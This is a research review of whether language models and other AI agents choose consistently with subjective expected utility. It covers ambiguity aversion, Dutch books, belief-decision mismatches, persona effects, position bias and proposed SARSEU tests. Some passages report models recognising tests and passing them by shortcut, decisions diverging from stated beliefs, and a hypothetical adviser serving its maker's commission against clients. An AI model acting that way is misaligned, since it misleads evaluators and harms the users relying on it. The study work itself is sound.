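Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, directly tested whether models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for expected utility. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more consistently than those that did not, across several model families and sizes.

The researchers then studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in more detail. With reasoning on, it switched sharply from the sure payment to the gamble once the gamble had the higher average payoff. It weighted each outcome by close to its stated probability and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. But when a prompt told the model to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoffs.

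Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a similar bet on an unknown mixture, without any emotional prompt. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion among reasoning models, which avoided unknown odds much more strongly than people typically do. These same models came closest to expected utility when the odds were known.

Preferring the known bet once doesn't violate SEU, since a model might assign a high probability to the unknown mixture containing few winning balls. A model violates SEU only if it also prefers the known bet when the winning and losing colours are swapped, because the two colours can't both be unlikely. The models avoided the unknown bet almost uniformly, which suggests a general aversion to unknown odds, but a test that swapped the colours would be much better evidence.

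### Do stated probabilities fit together?

An SEU agent needs one consistent set of probabilities, and language models often don't state one. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall within each of 14 ranges. The ranges overlapped, so consistent answers had to follow simple rules of addition. Each question went to the model in a new session, so it couldn't see its earlier answers.

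In one case, a model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall in a stock, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either of the two. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. Someone could bet at the model's odds on the small fall, on the small rise, and against the combination. If each winning bet paid out a third of a dollar, they would make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

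For each set of answers, the researchers calculated the largest profit an exploiter could guarantee per dollar staked. This profit averaged 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in forecasting accuracy, although those with more coherent probabilities tended to be more accurate.

The exact questions and prompts mattered too:

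- Adding questions about two stocks together raised the profit, even for a model that did well on simpler questions.
- Telling the model how often past returns had fallen into each range lowered it.
- Telling the model to count those past returns itself, and then use its judgement, raised it.
- Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it about tenfold.

Andrews and Sarkar calculated what an exploiter could earn if a model bet at its stated odds. The models made no bets, so we can't tell from this whether they would have noticed that they were being exploited. Chadwick and colleagues (2025), according to Andrews, observed that an exploiter could build Dutch books from language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their cyclic preferences. They also proposed correcting the models' answers afterwards to remove these weaknesses.

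Training can reduce incoherence without rewarding coherence directly. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model by reinforcement learning to forecast real events. Its forecasts became harder to exploit, although the reward depended only on what happened. This is likely because incoherence makes forecasts less accurate. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set does better on average across the events, however they turn out. Accuracy training is therefore a clear source of the pressure that Grace describes, but there is no comparable reason to expect it to remove ambiguity aversion, which concerns a model's choices rather than its predictions.

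### Do models act on what they say they believe?

A model's decisions could be inconsistent with the probabilities it states, even if those probabilities are coherent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this in four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, giving each model 200 cases per task, five times each. In one session the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it either made a diagnosis or declined to.

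If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about a patient, adding its decision to that probability should not better predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in one group. If that group has more heart disease than the other, the diagnoses must reflect information that the 30% left out.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. For diabetes, adding the decision made almost no difference except with Llama.

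Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's decisions moved in a consistent direction as its stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were compatible with decisions that never moved the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

These tests allow for any utility function and for random errors, so they are much less strict than the Irvine test. Unlike that test, they check whether a model's choices fit the probabilities it reports. A model that maximised SEU perfectly using probabilities it didn't report would fail, and some ambiguity-averse agents would pass. The failures therefore show that we can't fully trust what a model says about its beliefs, but they don't show that no consistent set of beliefs fits its choices.

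Other studies also find that models' choices only partly match what they say. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their own chance of success before deciding whether to accept contracts, and their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities stated by capable models are very informative, but that weaker models required different levels of confidence before acting when researchers reworded the same decision.

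Yamin and colleagues later used stated beliefs to work out what models value, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They needed the beliefs because different utilities can explain the same decision if the probabilities differ. A model that chooses to treat a patient might think that illness is likely, or that missing an illness would be terrible. SARSEU avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to report its beliefs.

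### The missing test

Andrews proposed using SARSEU to evaluate and train models. Andrews ran no training experiments, as *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) noted a month later. That paper's own experiments are based on Dutch books, not SARSEU.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, comes closest to an SEU test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by now, chose which insurance claims to investigate and which Ellsberg-style urns to bet on, with about 300 choices in each condition. Helzner assumed that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to

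exp(α × expected utility of the option),

and estimated α. When α is zero, the model chooses at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always picking the option with the highest expected utility. The experiment varied temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. It detected a systematic effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task.

This measures how closely a model follows expected utility, assuming that expected utility is the right description of its choices. It can't show whether another theory would describe them better. The estimated beliefs could also take almost any pattern across the 30 claims or urns. Helzner acknowledges these limits and doesn't use the results to test for ambiguity aversion or to judge how rational either model is overall.

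These studies all test language models. None tests a policy trained by reinforcement learning to play a game or control a robot, although coherence arguments are meant to apply to such agents too. Rawat also reports no GARP tests on policies trained with the newer alignment objectives.

Reinforcement learning aims to maximise expected reward, but that aim doesn't establish that an agent chooses consistently. Rawat stresses that training can settle on a suboptimal policy without warning, and that the result can depend on the settings and the starting point. Even a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward in training might choose inconsistently between options it rarely met during training.

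### Do models fail in the way people do?

Economists often describe human choices with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses, weigh losses more heavily, and distort probabilities. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that the theory often predicted AI models' choices, though the results depended heavily on the scenario. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that the theory described eight of nine models better than the alternatives did.

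In the same study, however, the models' choices mostly tracked expected value and showed weak and inconsistent loss aversion, so they were not very human. Their loss-aversion scores ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. Most models did prefer a sure payment to a gamble with the same average payoff.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Small gambles with known odds | Usually risk-averse | The newest are often close to risk-neutral |
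| Higher stakes | More cautious | Several leading models are more cautious |
| Losses | Usually count more than gains | Often count about the same |
| Unknown odds | Many avoid them | Reasoning models avoid them almost always |
| SEU with budgets | Almost nobody passes | No test |

The similarities could come from human writing, and the differences from models' ability to do the arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that leading models may have learned their caution at high stakes from people, but think safety training might explain it equally well. Newer models don't all change in the same direction. Claude Opus 5.5 was more risk-averse than Opus 5 and often refused to choose.

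If the weaker form of the coherence argument is right, the most obvious and damaging violations should disappear first. The results fit this prediction reasonably well. Models now reject clearly worse investments and rank investments consistently. Their probabilities still conflict in small ways, and reasoning models still avoid unknown odds. But their moral rankings still change with the order of the stories, and coherence did not rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family. Models may be most consistent when they can reduce a choice to a calculation. A set of budgets with unknown odds would test whether they stay consistent when they must supply the probabilities themselves.

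## Which parts of the human experiment do not carry over to AI systems?

Nobody has run that test on an AI system, so people's results are still the closest evidence on how one would do. Applying them to AI requires arguing that AI systems share whatever makes people violate SEU, and the human experiments didn't settle what that is. Slips, simple rules, shifting beliefs and settled preferences may all play a part, and AI systems resemble people much more in some of these respects than in others.

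### One person, many characters

A subject in Irvine was the same person throughout the experiment and kept any winnings, so it was reasonable to expect the 20 choices to be consistent with one another. It is harder to say which of a language model's choices should be consistent. Companies train a model to act as a helpful assistant, but a short instruction can make it answer as someone else.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) searched inside two open models for a pattern of activity that tracks which task the model prefers. The pattern they found in the helpful assistant also predicted the choices of other characters the model plays, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the reverse of the assistant's. In one of the models, changing this activity changed the choices. The characters seem to share some of the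 mechanism that produces preferences, even when their preferences differ.

Pooling the choices of two such characters can produce a violation that neither commits. Suppose a model answers Monday's question from the two-day example as a farmer and Tuesday's as a sailor. Both have logarithmic utility, so they spend a share of the budget on each asset equal to the probability they give its state. The farmer thinks the chance of rain is 8/9, spends 8 of the 9 tokens on rain and buys (4, 1). The sailor thinks it is 3/8, spends 3 of the 8 tokens on rain and buys (3, 5). Each maximises SEU, but the combined record fails the test.

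A failure across roles is therefore weak evidence that any one character has conflicting preferences, but whoever runs the model could still lose money. The farmer would pay 80 cents for a promise of a dollar if it rains, and the sailor would sell the same promise for 50 cents. A middleman who trades small amounts with both keeps 30 cents for each dollar promised, whether or not it rains.

The wording of a prompt can change a model's answers even when its role stays the same. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money would make up for an inconvenience to their user, such as a wait. Switching the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, sometimes up to a hundredfold, and differences in the cost of living did not clearly explain the pattern. A bilingual person might also answer a little differently in each language, but a hundredfold difference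 would be unlikely.

### Hypothetical money

The students in Irvine played for real money and still failed, so a lack of incentives was not their main problem. A model that divides tokens between two accounts receives no money, so changing the payment rules or the stakes changes only its prompt. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), deleting the payment rules lowered a GPT model's CCEI by only 0.004, while multiplying the stakes by 10, 100 or 1,000 lowered a Qwen model's score substantially.

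With nothing at stake, a model might fail only because it has no use for the money, or pass because it is good at imitating an investor. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a stake they can deliver. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. The models sorted words, wrote crossword clues, answered questions from the website Quora and began professional assignments. This setup shows which tasks a model picks when it has to do them, but it involves no probabilities, so it can reveal a cycle but not a violation of SEU.

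Even consistent preferences may have little effect on behavior outside the experiment that revealed them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly in exchange for good work on realistic tasks. The offers had no reliable effect on the quality of the work. People often work harder for things they want, so we can infer more from a person's choices between prizes than from a model's.

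### Different mistakes

A person may get bored by the fifteenth budget or let go of the slider too early. A model that sees each budget in a new session doesn't get tired or remember earlier rounds. If fatigue and slips caused most human failures, we should expect models to do better.

But models make mistakes that people rarely make. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investments labelled A and B, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 chose the same label almost every time. This is harmless when the investments are identical, but it can change the choice when one is slightly better. Suppose a model prefers investment X to Y by 0.4 units but also favours whichever option comes first by 1 unit. It favours X by 1.4 units when X comes first and Y by 0.6 units when Y comes first, so it always chooses the first option.

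Buchanan and Foster remove position bias by showing each menu in both orders and taking half the difference between the two gaps. Here the model's preference for X, apart from position, is (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4. Andrews would count inconsistencies between wordings of the same problem as violations, and Wang and colleagues count cycles caused by position bias as violations too.

We should correct for the order of the options if we want to know whether a model has a stable preference underneath its position bias. If we want to know whether the model is safe to use as a buyer, we should not correct for it, because a seller can choose which product to list first, and the bias does not cancel out over many repetitions as slips tend to.

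### What the models have read

Most members of the survey panel had probably never heard of Savage or Ellsberg, but language models have learned from text that includes decision theory textbooks, discussions of both paradoxes and many descriptions of people making choices.

A model that avoids bets with unknown odds may have picked up the habit from human writing, which weakens the evidence from its resemblance to people. If it did, it is not an independent case of a capable agent that came to dislike ambiguity. The transfer argument can still use the resemblance, because copying is one way for a model to share people's failures.

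Reading can also help a model pass for uninteresting reasons. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. They think this matters less in their experiment, because no task is obviously the "right" one to choose. But an SEU test has a textbook answer, so a model that recognised the test could pass by spending the same share of every budget on each asset, without considering the odds. New prices and invented events make it harder to recall an answer, but they don't prevent this shortcut.

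### Reward is not the same as utility

Reinforcement learning looks like a reason to expect expected-utility maximisers. It searches for a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected reward,

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This has the same form as expected utility, with reward in place of utility. But J is the yardstick training uses to compare policies, and the policy it produces need not represent J or try to increase it. Evolution selected people for having surviving descendants, and many people use contraception.

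*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a system can consistently miss what its makers wanted. Its average behaviour may differ from what the training objective rewards, or the objective may differ from what the makers intended. The paper also points out that a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning and has to be trained to act like one.

Wang and colleagues found some preferences in models that are hard to explain by reward. They let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. With output length held equal across tasks, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was generally larger in more capable models. Developers have good reason to reward models for doing tedious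 work, so Wang and colleagues think developers did not intend to train this preference. The researchers could not compare the models with versions from before this training, so they can't say where the preference came from.

Training also has less influence on choices that rarely arise during it. Rawat explains that exact planning methods update the value of every action in every situation, while reinforcement learning updates only the actions it tries. However, a neural network will carry some of what it learns over to new situations.

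Training can still remove a violation of SEU if the violation lowers reward on the training tasks. Suppose a policy repeatedly chooses between an urn with known even odds that pays $10 on a win and an urn with an unknown mixture that pays $10.50. Across training, the unknown urn also wins half the time. A policy that always avoids it earns 25 cents less per choice on average, so training will push the policy toward choosing it. If both urns pay $10, avoiding the unknown urn doesn't lower average reward, so training doesn't push the policy to change.

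Engineers can also choose an objective that rewards caution. In robust reinforcement learning, which Rawat discusses together with ambiguity aversion, they train a policy to do well under the worst of several possible models of the environment. This objective is close to MEU, so a policy that learned it perfectly could violate SEU while doing what its designers intended.

### A failing model can be retrained

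People get somewhat more consistent with practice, as they did in the menu experiment. But nobody can adjust a person's preferences directly, and Ellsberg's theorists kept their choices after seeing the conflict.

Developers can change a model's weights. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, using the utility function

V = expected return − β × expected squared return,

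where a higher β means more risk aversion. For each pair of investments, they calculated how strongly an agent with the chosen β should favour one over the other, and trained the model to match. They then tested it on new pairs. The targets were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the estimates from the model's choices were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

| Consistency score (1 is perfect) | Before training | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
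|---|---|---|---|
| Treats identical investments alike | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Transitive rankings | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Unaffected by adding a worse option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

The training almost eliminated the position bias between identical investments, although two of the three scores fell for the more risk-averse version. So we can't treat a model's failure as a lasting fact about that kind of system, as we might treat a human failure as a lasting fact about people. If the failure becomes embarrassing or expensive, the developer can probably reduce it, at least on similar problems. All the new pairs were investments in the same format, so the result doesn't show that the model would handle risk the same way when planning a journey or defending a network.

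### People as an existence proof

The differences so far mostly weaken the argument by analogy. They have much less effect on the argument that uses people as a counterexample, because it doesn't require AI systems to resemble people. People build hospitals and land spacecraft, yet none of the 154 people whose choices Dembo and colleagues analysed fitted expected utility exactly. An agent can therefore be very capable without satisfying SEU.

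Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that people are not "sufficiently advanced", and that stronger optimisation would remove any violation that causes a large enough loss. This reply has some merit. The Irvine students who avoided the unknown bag despite its larger prize lost about 25 cents on average, compared with tossing a coin to pick their colour and betting on the unknown bag. Someone who faces this choice once can easily ignore the loss, but an automated trader that faced it a million times a day would lose about $250,000 daily, and its owner would want to fix the trader.

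After such a fix, the trader might favour the known bag only when the prizes were equal. SEU allows this, because an indifferent agent may break ties as it likes. So strong optimisation could almost eliminate a violation that is frequent and causes a measurable loss.

The reply is weaker for losses that are rare or hard to notice. It also makes the prediction less definite. If we call an agent sufficiently advanced only once it has stopped violating SEU, no human or AI result could count against the argument. To make the prediction testable, its defenders would need to say in advance how capable a system must be and which losses it should avoid.

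### Does capability bring coherence?

There is conflicting evidence on whether more capable agents are more coherent, partly because researchers measure different things. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. To test it, he recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, living creatures, well-known people and organisations. One group ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Within each broad category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

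The evidence consists of opinions from a small group who disagreed widely over what counted as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that smarter creatures may only seem less coherent because we understand less of what they are trying to do. A crow's behaviour may look messier than a sea anemone's only because we can guess the anemone's few aims. The scientists also thought living creatures were more coherent than AI models of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests evolution may be the reason, since extra intelligence persists only if it helps an animal survive and reproduce. If so, selection can make agents more coherent even if intelligence alone doesn't.

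Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They gave models the same question many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if the model's average answer is right and it errs only through random variation.

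Errors varied more on questions that took models longer to reason about. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced error-incoherence, as we would expect if much of the error was random.

Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, or less so. In an artificial task, they trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to that point, but a larger share of their remaining error was random. The researchers conclude that larger models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily.

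*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the "Hot Mess" experiments. It adds that a model which almost never errs can still have high error-incoherence, so the measure is weak evidence of whether a powerful system would pursue a goal effectively. A reply on behalf of the "Hot Mess" paper accepted some of the criticism and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name.

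The measure is even less informative about SEU. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices every time violates SEU without any variation, and one that maximises SEU with rare random slips has high error-incoherence if we measure its errors against the best choice. The 2026 results are evidence about how reliably models carry out long tasks, but they neither support nor undermine the claim that capable agents satisfy SEU.

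Wang and colleagues came closer to testing coherence, because they looked for cycles in models' choices between questions. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models. After the researchers excluded six models with a strong bias towards options in one position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the link nearly disappeared after a similar exclusion. So some of the gain in coherence comes from a reduction in position bias.

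Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning before answering seemed to matter more than model size. Together, these studies moderately support the idea that better models rank options more consistently, but none of them tests whether better models come closer to satisfying SEU.

### How to run the test on a model

The procedure that Andrews proposes would fill this gap. With some additions to deal with the differences from people, a researcher could run it as follows:

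1. State the outcomes before collecting any choices. They might be dollars in a client's account, and a separate check should show that the model takes more of them over fewer when everything else is equal.
2. Give the model one role for the whole batch, such as managing this client's savings, and keep the evidence about the uncertain event the same.
3. Generate budgets with random prices, and ask about each one in a new session. Random prices almost never produce the exact ties that can hide a GARP violation from the CCEI.
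4. Write each problem in several ways and vary the order of the accounts. Keep all the answers, and report the results both with and without averaging over these variations.
5. Test the choices for GARP and SARSEU, and calculate how far they are from passing.

The stakes could be more than imaginary dollars. In one experiment in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, researchers told models that their tokens would determine how much extra computing power the recipient got, how strongly its later answers would be steered towards helpful behaviour, or how many dollars a person received. A researcher could keep such promises, although the model could not check whether they had been kept.

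For the last step, Andrews proposes an index called E to replace minimal e. SARSEU compares pairs of payoffs in which the left-hand payoff is larger. Andrews keeps a pair only if the left-hand payoff is still larger after we multiply it by a number e between 0 and 1. Lowering e removes pairs until no list of the remaining pairs violates SARSEU. E is the highest e at which the record passes, so a perfect record scores 1.

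In the two-day record, the pairs (4, 1) and (5, 3) produced the violation. When e falls to 0.6, the second pair drops out, because 0.6 × 5 is no longer larger than 3. The only other way to pair these four payoffs, (4, 3) and (5, 1), already drops out at 0.75. So E is 0.6.

| Purchases (Monday, Tuesday) | Price of rain asset on Monday | Minimal e | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), (3, 5) | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
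| (3.01, 2.98), (3.99, 4.01) | 2 | 1 | 0.995 |
| (4, 1), (3, 5) | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

(All other prices are 1.)

The agent in the second row wants equal payoffs and makes tiny errors. Its minimal e is the same as the first agent's, but its E is almost perfect. This difference matters because training works by small adjustments. If a model's purchases move slightly closer to fitting SEU but the order of the payoffs stays the same, minimal e doesn't change and so provides no training signal. E changes smoothly with the payoffs as long as they are all above zero.

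The third row shows a weakness of E. At a price of 1.01, misreading prices by only 1% would explain the first agent's choices, but its E is still 0.6. E uses prices only to decide whether a list of pairs violates the axiom, so it can jump when a price changes slightly. A researcher who wants to understand a failure should report both measures.

Any score also needs comparison groups. Simulated random choosers would show how easy the test is, as they did for people, and shuffling the answers of several models would show whether each has its own consistent pattern. Simulated SEU agents with small errors would show how a nearly coherent agent scores. Another useful comparison is a chooser that always spends the same share on each asset, because it passes while ignoring everything about the event. To check that a model isn't doing the same, the researcher could run a second batch with different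 evidence and see whether the model's bets move in the right direction.

Researchers can give a model thousands of budgets with many assets, which is a much harder test than the one people took. To compare the model with people, they would also need to give it the original 20 budgets.

### What a pass would not show

One set of probabilities and one utility function would explain the choices of a model that passed, but both could be terrible, as Andrews points out. Suppose an AI savings adviser consistently picks the portfolio that earns its maker the most commission. Its choices could satisfy SARSEU while its clients lose money. It could also pass while treating it as certain that a worthless share will double in price. Consistency might even make a system with a bad goal more dangerous by helping it reach that goal.

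A pass would also mean less if the developer had trained the model on this kind of test. Andrews suggests using 1 − E as a penalty during training. A high E without that penalty would be evidence that ordinary training produces agents that fit SEU, as the coherence argument predicts. If the penalty was used, the same result would mainly be evidence that it worked on problems of that kind. Developers could reduce this problem by testing on kinds of problem left out of training. For example, they might train the model on grocery budgets and test how it divides its time between uncertain projects.

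Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, raise practical objections to penalties based on GARP. Such penalties might interfere with training in unexpected ways, developers would have to choose how much weight to give them, and the CCEI depends heavily on the design of the test. Aguiar and Kashaev instead put economic theory into the training data. They simulated 50,000 consumers by drawing random purchases and keeping only those that didn't create a GARP violation. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's model for predicting how quantities change over time, on these data.

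They tested the model on the same 154 people whose choices Dembo and colleagues analysed. It predicted each person's later purchases from their first 35. Fine-tuning reduced the error by 31% for the next purchase and by 17% to 18% over the next five, ten or fifteen. Some of the improvement may come from learning how prices and budgets limit what people can buy. Learning from perfectly consistent consumers was still useful, even though most of the real people violated GARP.

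Chronos-2 predicts people's purchases but doesn't buy anything itself. A language model could similarly learn what an expected-utility maximiser would buy and make the same purchases in a test, without choosing that way in its own tasks.
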